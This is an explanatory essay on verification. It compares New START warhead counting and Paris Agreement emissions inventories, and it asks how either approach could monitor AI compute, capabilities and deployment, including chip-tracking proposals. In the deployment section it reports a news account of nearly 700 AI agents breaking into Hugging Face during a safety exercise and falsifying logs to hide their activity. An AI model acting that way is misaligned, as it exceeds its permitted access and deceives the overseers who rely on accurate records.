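# Counting objects or trusting inventories: how arms control and climate monitoring apply to AI development

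## What monitoring has to establish, and what there is to monitor in AI

Arms control treaties and climate agreements both depend on each government being able to find out what the others are doing, but they do this in very different ways. Under a treaty such as New START, which capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, an inspector travels to a missile base that the host country has declared. The host gives her a list of the missiles there, with the number of warheads on each. She picks one missile, the crew opens its front section, and she counts the warheads and checks the number against the list.

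Greenhouse-gas monitoring is mostly desk work. An official in an environment ministry looks up how much diesel the country sold last year, say 10 million tonnes, and multiplies it by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning a tonne of the fuel (about 3.2 tonnes for diesel). The result, 32 million tonnes, goes into a table with the results for petrol, coal and gas. Specialists from other countries later review the table and the method, but they do not measure the emissions.

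Either approach, or a mix of the two, could in principle work for AI. A government might want to know how much computation went into another country's model, what the model can do, and where it is being used.

### Declarations, and how they can fail

*Monitoring* means gathering information about what a party has or does. *Verification* is the further step of judging, with some independence from that party, whether it keeps its commitments. A company can monitor its own data centres and a state can monitor its own power stations, but neither can verify its own compliance.

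The list at the missile base and the ministry's table are both *declarations*, statements a party makes under an agreement or a law about what it has or has done. At the base, outsiders use *counted-object verification*, in which they count or measure physical items and compare the result with the declaration or with a limit. The ministry's table is a *self-reported inventory*, a total that a party calculates from its own data by an agreed method and submits for review. Specialists then conduct an *expert review*, in which they check the method and consistency but do not normally measure anything themselves.

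A declaration has to be *correct*, meaning that what it states is true, and *complete*, meaning that it omits nothing the party should have declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, uses the same two terms for states' declarations. Evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other. If the list gives three warheads for a missile and the inspector counts three, she has good evidence of correctness for that missile, and some for the whole base, since the host could not know which missile she would choose. But she has learned nothing about an undeclared missile in a forest 500 kilometres away. The ministry's inventory can also be incorrect or incomplete. A wrong emission factor makes it incorrect, and a careful reviewer may well spot the error. If the inventory omits diesel smuggled over the border, it is incomplete, and the reviewer cannot discover the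 omission by rechecking the multiplication.

### What makes a commitment verifiable

Some commitments are far easier to check than others. Owen Greene (1994), in *On Verifiability, and How it Could Matter for International Environmental Agreements*, explains why by splitting verifiability into two parts. *Monitorability* is the ability to observe or measure the activity or substance that a commitment covers, and *assessability* is the ability to compare the measurement with the promise. A commitment needs both to be verifiable. If a treaty obliges its parties to make "reasonable efforts", even perfect information about their conduct will not settle whether they complied. Greene noticed that negotiators may leave the standard vague on purpose, choosing an activity that everyone can observe and tightening the standard when the politics allow.

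How easily something can be monitored depends partly on its physical and social traits. A large, fixed factory is easier to watch than small, movable items, and a permanent activity is easier to watch than a single event. Work that involves thousands of ordinary civilians is harder to hide than work by a few soldiers or officials. The form of the commitment also matters, because bans are usually easier to verify than limits above zero. For example, an observer can establish more reliably whether a country dumped any nuclear waste at sea than whether it stayed within a quota.

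Existing data systems also matter, because governments are reluctant to pay for new ones just to check a treaty, and the purpose of a system affects its numbers. In Greene's example, a government's cattle count tends to be too low if it is used to tax herds and too high if it is used to hand out subsidies. Negotiators can avoid the effect of a steady bias by setting the target against a baseline, say ten per cent fewer cattle than in 1990, since the same bias affects both years. This works only if the data system stays the same. If the country replaces its cattle tax with a cattle subsidy in between, the national herd appears to grow even if the number of cattle hasn't changed.

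Whether a commitment can be verified also depends on the society being monitored. A government in an open, pluralist country has trouble hiding anything that involves many civilians, and whistle-blowers or the opposition may expose a false report. A weak state may not know what powerful groups inside it are doing, even if its officials are honest. The same commitment may also be verifiable by one party but not by another, because rich countries, above all the United States, have national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems) that give them a view of other states that poorer parties lack.

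Usually only the state can collect data across a whole economy, so outsiders have to rely on numbers from the government they are checking. Greene thought this was less of a problem than it seems, because governments need accurate energy statistics for their own economic purposes and so have a reason not to falsify them just to make their emissions look lower. If outsiders can also see the raw data from several agencies, a government that wants to cheat has to falsify all of it consistently. But he accepted that a country could keep two sets of books, and that some parties will not be satisfied without inspections or independent data.

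Where direct measurement is impractical, calculation may be enough, provided that everyone accepts the method. The ministry could in theory put a sensor in every chimney and exhaust pipe, but it can calculate a national emissions figure at far lower cost from fuel data, the carbon content of each fuel and how efficiently each fuel burns.

A *proxy* is a more drastic step, because it changes what the parties promise. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, exists to limit chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which come from emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals. Its limits, however, apply to "consumption", which has a special meaning in the treaty:

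consumption = production + imports − exports

Factories and customs posts can keep records of all three quantities, whereas CFCs may leak unmonitored from old refrigerators for years. Greene explained the choice partly by how easy these quantities are to monitor and partly by how easy they are to regulate. He drew the same lesson from oil pollution, where rules on tanker design may work better than rules on discharges in the open sea.

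Methane was his hardest case. Nobody could reliably check a promise to cut a country's methane emissions by 10 per cent over a decade, because the uncertainty about some sources outweighs the good data on others. But a government could divide the promise into specific pledges that outsiders can check, such as keeping the area of its rice paddies constant and cutting the time they spend under water by 30 per cent. It would then work to meet these pledges rather than the emissions target, so if the science linking the pledges to methane is wrong, it could keep them all and still miss the target.

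Greene called his paper a thinkpiece. He illustrated his categories with examples and left open how often worries about verification had shaped environmental treaties. Whatever the answer, the categories can still be used as a set of questions to ask about a new subject.

### Compute, capabilities and deployment

Companies make large AI models by *training* them: engineers run enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks through a model, and a program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it until the output improves. The arithmetic takes place on *AI chips*, processors designed for such calculations. A big training run can occupy many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, in data centres that provide the power and cooling. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

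Chips and data centres are a *stock*, which somebody could in principle count at any moment. Training compute is a *flow* that builds up while the chips run. Engineers can calculate it from the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the work achieved (*utilisation*) and the running time. Chips are therefore comparable to the missiles in the opening scenes, and operations to the carbon dioxide. Large data centres are promising objects to monitor by Greene's criteria because of their size, fixed location and heavy use of electricity, but a single chip is small and easy to move. Chips also look the same after a training run as before it, so an inspector cannot learn what their owner did with them by counting them.

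*Capabilities* are what a model can do, such as write working software or find a way into a computer network. They are a *property* of the model, which an outsider can test for but cannot add up. Neither opening scene offers a close parallel. The inspector at the missile base, for instance, counts warheads without checking whether they would go off. The usual instrument is a *capability evaluation*, in which testers might set the model to attack a simulated network. Assessability is difficult here because the parties would have to agree on which result, in which test, shows too much capability.

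*Deployment* means putting a trained model to use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. It is a *flow* of answers and completed tasks, and whoever runs the model tends to hold the detailed records. Fewer people are in a position to observe use inside the company. Greene worried about governments and industries that distort their own data, but with AI the monitored software may also try to falsify the records, a risk that cattle statistics don't have. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, described how nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a string of actions on its own, and these ones tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

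Lawmakers already use compute as a proxy for capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Capabilities are the concern, but a company can calculate compute before anyone tests the model. The Montreal Protocol similarly uses quantities of CFCs as a proxy for the damage they do. Compute is a weaker proxy because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does much the same damage whenever a factory makes it.

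### Monitoring on the agenda in late 2026

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the risk that AI systems will speed up AI development beyond anyone's control (reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that development, which they believe do not yet exist. According to Fortune (2026), this would involve verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune also reported that some experts favour a deal like those used in nuclear arms control.

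The signatories want to build on work "already underway to monitor frontier model releases", but they don't specify in their request what to measure or who should measure it. Releases are also an awkward place to start because, when AI systems help to develop other AI systems, much of that work happens inside a company before it releases anything. A monitor who watches releases therefore sees the result some time later.

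The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and on a dialogue to exchange views about risks and benefits. This is the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired a first round that month, and that the two sides set the next one for 27 November.

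An incident channel carries declarations. One government tells the other that something has happened, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Even this requires reporting rules. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, had a similar list for the November round. It called for a common definition of "major risk", then rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and some consequence for failing to report. Much of this again concerns assessability, because until the two sides agree on what an incident is, silence from either government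 could mean that nothing happened or that something happened that it did not count as an incident.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raised a worse case, in which AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. It is unclear how the other government could assure that country that no deliberate attack was under way. Without evidence, the affected country would have little reason to trust such an assurance, even though much would depend on it.

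Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which would bring capabilities into the talks. This would still fall short of inspecting each other's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the same paper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

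Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be or how the two countries would apply them. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide which operations are major or how much human participation is enough. The understanding does badly on both of Greene's criteria, because a commander's part in a decision is not something an inspector can count, and without a definition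 of "major", even a full record of the decision might not show whether anyone had broken the rule.

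## The case for counting physical objects

Inspectors can count missiles, unlike a commander's share in a decision, because missiles are large, expensive and fairly few. American and Russian inspectors had been counting the other country's missiles for about two decades when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The treaty was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, and inspections ran almost without a break for the first nine years.

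### What counted and what didn't

New START set three limits for each country, which the US Defense Department lists in its summary of the treaty. The table shows these limits beside the figures the two governments announced in February 2018, when the limits took effect. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported those figures.

| Limit | What it covered | Russia | United States |
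|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed nuclear bomber | 1,444 | 1,350 |
| 700 | Deployed long-range missiles and deployed nuclear bombers | 527 | 652 |
| 800 | Missile launchers and nuclear bombers, deployed or not | 779 | 800 |

A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube from which a missile takes off, and under New START it counted as deployed only if it had a missile in it. The negotiators of the 1991 START treaty used cruder rules. They assumed that nearly every launcher held a missile, and they credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads. A State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, notes that launchers awaiting elimination still counted as deployed under the old rules, although many of them could no longer launch anything. New START's negotiators switched to counting the actual warheads on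 each missile, which made the total more accurate but meant that someone had to inspect the missiles.

Even then, the inspectors counted nuclear weapons only indirectly. On a missile, they counted *reentry vehicles*, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere. For bombers, the two governments agreed to count each nuclear bomber as one warhead, although some can carry a dozen or more. According to the Defense Department, they did this because neither side kept armed bombers waiting on the runway any more.

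Warheads in storage did not count. Taejun Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads each, so the limit of 1,550 did not cover most of either arsenal. Missiles and launchers were a proxy in Greene's sense. A stored warhead cannot reach another continent without something to carry it, and silos and submarines are far easier to count than warheads in a bunker.

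### How the counting worked

Suppose Russia has built a new solid-fuelled missile. At least 48 hours before it leaves the factory, Russia has to notify the United States through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments run for such messages. The missile carries a *unique identifier*, a number recorded in a shared database with the missile's type and location. When the missile moves to a base, Russia sends another notification and the entry changes. Both countries had to supply their first full set of data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), and they updated it every six months.

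The identifiers make omissions riskier. If an inspector finds a missile whose number is missing from the database, or one that the database lists at another base, that single missile is evidence of a violation.

Satellites and other national technical means cover the whole country, including places inspectors may not visit. The two governments promised not to interfere with these systems or conceal their forces from them, though the State Department (2010) noted exceptions for weather shelters and the usual covers at missile bases. Satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine in port but can't show how many reentry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty allowed visits to check.

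Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. In these ten, called Type One inspections, the inspectors flew in and then named the base they wanted to see. Briefing slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee illustrate this with pictures from the older START treaty. At the base, the host declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile on which to count them. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count each one. They could also read the missile's identifier. At the end, the heads of both teams signed a factual report. Negotiators had settled the procedure in such detail that the rules allowed inspectors "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

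The host gives its figures before the inspectors choose a missile. If a missile has an extra warhead, the host can declare it, which raises its total, or leave it off the list and hope that the inspectors choose a different missile.

One missile per visit is a small sample, but a government that cheats has to get away with it year after year. Take a country with 500 deployed missiles that secretly adds one warhead to 25 of them, or 5 per cent. If inspectors choose at random and check ten missiles a year, the chance that they find at least one of the 25 in the first year is

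1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

and within three years it is almost 80 per cent. The country would have run this risk for 25 warheads, less than 2 per cent of what the treaty allows. A single extra warhead would probably escape notice, with a chance of discovery of about 2 per cent a year, but one warhead makes little difference to a force of 1,550.

The other eight inspections, called Type Two, covered places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges. They also let inspectors return to formerly declared sites to check that nobody was using those sites to evade the treaty. Neither country could demand to search a place that the other had never declared. The United States would have had to rely on satellites and spies to find a missile hidden in a forest.

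Both governments used these rights fully. In 2011 each conducted 18 inspections, the most the treaty allowed, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2018 the Arms Control Association reported 252 inspections, equal to the maximum of 18 a year for each country over seven years. The two countries had also exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or nearly six a day. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators, told the Council on Foreign Relations that both countries had grown used to having their forces "laid bare to the other side".

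### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had gone further in one respect. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Once they had destroyed the existing ones, the remaining worry was new production. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on to make a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from the outside. The United States therefore kept up to thirty inspectors at the factory gate from 1988 to 2001 to check every load large enough to contain a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. One American inspector at Votkinsk called the work monotonous, since months could go by without a missile to inspect.

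This method, *portal monitoring*, gives much better evidence of completeness than a visit to a missile base. Inspectors at the gate can check whatever comes out, so they don't depend on the host's list. But the method is expensive and covers only the factory they are watching. The United States kept inspectors at Votkinsk under the 1991 START treaty until late 2009, but New START's negotiators dropped the arrangement in favour of the 48-hour notice and the identifiers. By then Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force, and a secret stockpile seemed much less likely than during the Cold War.

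### How the counting stopped

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed how to resume them but could not agree, according to Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia refused it.

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the New START treaty, and it stopped sending notifications the same day. According to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the US government considered the suspension legally invalid but responded with countermeasures. The United States withheld its own data update in March, and in June it stopped most of its notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

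The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what the United States could still establish in 2024 without inspections, data or notifications. American officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits. But they thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year, and they could not tell whether it had exceeded that limit by a small number at times. This is one party's judgement about another, and the evidence for it is in a classified annex. Still, it is plausible that satellites and other intelligence would reveal a large build-up, while only inspections and declarations could reveal a few extra warheads on existing missiles. The State Department also accepted that even with inspections it would not have known the exact number.

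The episode shows that counting is vulnerable because inspectors can work only while the host lets them in. But the United States learned of the refusal at once. A government can keep submitting a false inventory every year, but it cannot keep foreign inspectors out without their government finding out.

New START had a ten-year term, and its parties could extend it by no more than five years, so it had to expire by 2026. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United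 States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, wrote in October 2026 that since February the two countries had had no formal treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty. It also wrote that Washington would consider new limits only if China accepted them too. According to Kang, China's position is that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first, because it has only a little over 600 warheads. When Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three leaders promised dialogues on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits or inspections.

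Agreeing on limits would not automatically bring the inspectors back. The Federation of American Scientists warns that budget cuts at the State Department and at the offices responsible for nuclear non-proliferation and intelligence have left the United States less able to carry out a successor treaty.

### The argument for counting chips

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that such a treaty is practical to verify through hardware, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a developer needs thousands of them to build a leading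 model. In 2025, sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000.

Monitors would count chips instead of launchers, as a proxy for the training compute that the drafters want to limit. New chips come from a few suppliers, so monitors could track them from the factory, much as the Americans did with missiles at Votkinsk. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power consumption, whistle-blowers and intelligence. They would also use *challenge inspections*, in which one party demands to visit a site it finds suspicious. New START gave neither side the right to demand such visits to undeclared sites.

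The draft is meant for governments that distrust each other. The United States and China would each want to check for itself that the other had no secret project, so the agreement supports each country's own intelligence gathering as well as joint verification. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also assumes that a government may see an advantage in cheating and can put a state's full resources into it. If that is right, a total that each government calculates for itself will not reassure the other, however careful the method.

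Counting could also begin soon. According to Scher and Thiergart, international inspectors could visit data centres with today's tools, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several of them. But their claim about existing tools applies mainly to finding and tracking chips, and most of the other methods in their report would need years of research first. They suggest that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access, which is a lot to ask of rivals.

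The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than sixteen H100s provide outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster poses little threat to the ban. But it would reach 10²² in about two weeks, so it could complete a run that needed approval without anyone noticing.

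### A chip has more than one use

A warhead has only one purpose, so a country with more deployed warheads than the treaty allows has broken it, whatever it intends to do with them. Chips are *dual-use*, meaning that the ones that train a prohibited model can also answer customers' questions or help to design a drug, so counting them doesn't show how they are used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. If an inspector counts 10,000 chips there in March and again in September, she can be fairly sure that none have left, but the owner could have carried out dozens of prohibited training runs in between.

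Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors must monitor what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Inspectors would begin by distinguishing training from *inference*, the running of a finished model. At first, they would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could take over some of the work, reducing the need for inspections.

Scher and Thiergart propose a more specific method, restricting the connections between chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a model writes, but it is too slow for the much larger volumes of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. The owner therefore could not efficiently combine many groups for one big training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need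 access to the hardware to check that nobody had added a cable.

They also describe a form of bookkeeping in which the number of chips is the starting point:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified chip-hours

The data centre keeps a register of its work, and monitors verify as much of it as they can. The unverified remainder must be too small to hide a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If monitors can verify 90 per cent of those hours, the rest could still supply 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at half of an H100's peak speed, which is over the limit. If they can verify 99 per cent, the remainder falls to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but an operator could still exceed the limit by combining the unverified hours from eight months. The calculation also fails if the site has chips that nobody has counted.

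One way to verify an entry in the register is to repeat part of the work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work on this, and research that Mauricio Baker and his colleagues were then preparing. Baker had drawn lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification in 2023. The work would have to be repeated in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

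The analogy with warheads therefore holds only in part, because the count would be an input to verification, whereas under New START it largely determined whether a country was complying. A closer parallel is the heavy bomber, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States and Russia agreed not to count bombers equipped only for conventional weapons. They required each other to demonstrate the results of such conversions and, with a temporary exception, banned nuclear and conventional bombers from sharing a base. These rules work because converting an aircraft takes time and leaves visible traces. The owner of a chip, by contrast, can switch it from inference to training by loading different software. Chips physically capable only of inference would be more like converted bombers, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the things governments should start developing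 early. Even visible conversions can lead to disputes, though. In 2018 Russia complained about how the United States had converted some of its submarine launchers and B-52 bombers.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods, because better algorithms would make models trained within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit more capable over time. Some of that research needs few chips or none, so this part of the treaty would rely on interviews and whistle-blowers.

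## The case for self-reported inventories with expert review

American inspectors had to track several hundred Russian missiles, but greenhouse gases come from more than a billion vehicles, as well as boilers, cattle, rice paddies and rubbish tips, and inspectors could not visit them all. Governments therefore calculate their emissions from statistics, as the environment ministry did with its diesel sales. Every party to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, must use the methods in guidelines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published in 2006.

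### From coal and cows to a national total

For each type of source, the compilers of an inventory multiply two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

*Activity data* are quantities such as the tonnes of coal a country burned or the number of dairy cows it kept, and the emission factor is the gas emitted per tonne or per cow. The compilers convert gases other than carbon dioxide into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Then they add everything up.

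The IPCC offers three levels of method, called *tiers*. For Tier 1, a country needs only its own statistics, which it multiplies by a default emission factor from the guidelines. A ministry might multiply the number of dairy cows in the country by a standard figure for the region. Tier 2 uses a factor specific to the country's conditions, which for cows depends on their weight, feed and milk yield. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual sites, such as readings from gas analysers in power station chimneys. Higher tiers are usually more accurate but cost more.

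The detailed rules for reporting under the Paris Agreement come from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention of 1992, whose secretariat also runs the process. Under these rules, countries should concentrate on *key categories*, the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent of the total, along with those that matter most to the trend. A country should use a higher tier for these where the guidelines recommend it. If it lacks the resources, it may use Tier 1 but has to explain why.

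The rules also require a country that has no number for a source to enter a code, such as "NO" if the activity does not occur there, "NE" if nobody has estimated it, or "C" if the figure is confidential. A source counts as small enough for "NE" only if it emits less than 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year, the cut-off is 200,000 tonnes. The codes show readers which gaps the ministry knows about, but they don't reveal smuggled diesel, which has no row of its own in the table.

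A second calculation may catch such an omission. Countries should calculate their carbon dioxide from fuel once from what power stations, factories and drivers burned, and again from the national fuel supply (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks). If the coal supply is 10 million tonnes larger than the amount users report burning, one set of statistics is wrong. Both sets usually come from the same government, but Greene noted that a government that cheats has to make them match.

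### How the errors combine

A country must also estimate how far its figures may be off. Suppose it burned 100 million tonnes of coal, give or take 5 per cent, and each tonne released 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 10 per cent. Its emissions from coal were then 200 million tonnes. To find the uncertainty of a product, the compilers square the two percentages, add them and take the square root:

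√(5² + 10²) ≈ 11 per cent

The result is 200 million tonnes, plus or minus about 22 million. The combined uncertainty is less than 15 per cent because the two errors have separate causes, so they are unlikely to both be at their worst in the same direction. Each range is meant to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value.

The combined uncertainty depends mostly on the larger error. If the country analyses its own coal and narrows the uncertainty of the emission factor from 10 to 3 per cent, the combined figure falls to about 6 per cent. If it instead narrows the uncertainty of its coal statistics from 5 to 1 per cent, the combined figure falls only to 10 per cent. A ministry can use this arithmetic to decide where to spend its money, in this case on moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

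When the compilers add sources together, they combine the errors in tonnes. Say the country's livestock emit the equivalent of 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with an uncertainty of 50 per cent, or 10 million tonnes. The uncertainty of the two sources together is

√(22² + 10²) ≈ 24 million tonnes

on a total of 220 million, which is still 11 per cent. A small source that nobody understands well makes little difference to the total, so it makes sense to concentrate on key categories.

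Trends are often more reliable than totals. If the country burns 90 million tonnes of coal the following year, its coal emissions fall by 10 per cent whether the true emission factor is 1.8 or 2.2, as long as the type of coal stays the same. An error in the factor is the kind of steady bias that Greene described for cattle counts. The UNFCCC rules require a government that adopts a better method to recalculate earlier years with it, so that a change of method doesn't look like a cut in emissions.

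This arithmetic accounts only for honest errors in the input figures. If an official deliberately lowers the coal figure by 20 per cent, the stated uncertainty is still 11 per cent.

### Questions without penalties

Under the Paris Agreement, governments submit a *biennial transparency report*. It contains the inventory and an account of progress towards the country's nationally determined contribution, the target it set for itself. Reporting is optional for the least developed countries and small island states.

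A team of specialists then conducts the *technical expert review*. They send their questions at least four weeks before the main review week, and the government should make every reasonable effort to answer within two weeks. The specialists may work from home, meet in one place or visit the country if it consents. They may ask for unpublished data, which the government can require them to keep confidential. At the end of the review week they give the government a draft list of improvements. An improvement is a "recommendation" if the country has not done something the rules say it "shall" do, and an "encouragement" if the rule is not mandatory. The government can comment on the draft report before the UNFCCC publishes the final version.

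Reviewers check whether the report follows the rules and how far the country has come towards its own target. They may not make political judgements, or say whether the target is ambitious enough or whether climate policies are adequate. Developing countries can claim *flexibility*, which lets them report in less detail if they lack the capacity. They decide whether they need it, and the reviewers may not question the decision. Of 66 developing countries, 47 used flexibility in their first reports, according to VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu*.

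Some countries promise deeper emissions cuts if they receive foreign money or technology. Under guidance in the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), reviewers should also leave it to the country to judge whether those conditions were met.

After the review, other governments question the country. They submit some questions online, then the country presents at a UN climate session and answers more, as Icmeli (2026) outlines in *Transparency Outlook*. Every party has to take part.

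Finally, the agreement has a compliance committee, which reaffirmed its "non-adversarial and non-punitive nature" in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee opens a case without asking the government if a report is missing, but it needs the government's consent to address "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a submitted report and the rules. In July 2026 its members were still working out what should count as significant and persistent. They also disagreed about whether to name publicly 12 countries that had failed to submit a report or a new target and had ignored all the committee's letters.

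The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave reviewers more power. It set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, so an inventory that understated emissions could hide a violation. If part of an inventory was incomplete or departed from the IPCC's methods, and the government did not fix it, the reviewers could calculate an *adjustment*, their own figure to replace the government's. They chose a cautious figure, meaning a high one for the years in which the limit applied, so that a country could not gain from poor reporting. If the government objected, a compliance committee decided. The committee could also suspend a country from trading emission permits, as it did with Greece in 2008 over weaknesses in its system for compiling inventories.

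Under the Paris Agreement, a reviewer who thinks a country's emission factor for coal should be 2.2 rather than 2.0 can only recommend a correction. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could have put the higher number into the accounts. But Kyoto's limits never applied to China or other developing countries. The United States did not ratify the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin.

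### The first round of reports

Governments had to submit their first reports by 31 December 2024. The table shows the position on 10 July 2026, based on the UNFCCC compliance committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

| Stage | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| Obliged to report | 119 |
| Had submitted everything required | 105 |
| Still had something missing | 14 |
| Least developed countries and small island states that had chosen to report | 28 of 75 |
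| Had gone through expert review | 84 |
| Had answered questions from other governments | 49 |

Eighty-eight per cent of the countries required to report had done so, though some were more than a year late. The first 109 countries to report produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to VTC News.

The reviews have fallen behind. By July, roughly 50 of the 133 countries that had reported were still waiting for one, and the second reports are due on 31 December 2026. A government first reviewed after that date can't use the findings to improve its second report. The 50 reviews completed in 2024 and 2025 took more than 300 experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026), and the compliance committee stressed that the work needs enough funding. The questioning by other governments is further behind. The UNFCCC had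 scheduled 37 more countries for November, which would leave 108 still to be questioned.

It is hard to say how well the committee's letters and reminders work. In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases over missing reports and missing targets. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, counted roughly 59 still pending in August 2026, which matches the 45 missing targets and 14 missing sets of reports that the UNFCCC listed in July. About 150 cases had closed without any penalty, but many of those governments might have sent their documents late even without a reminder.

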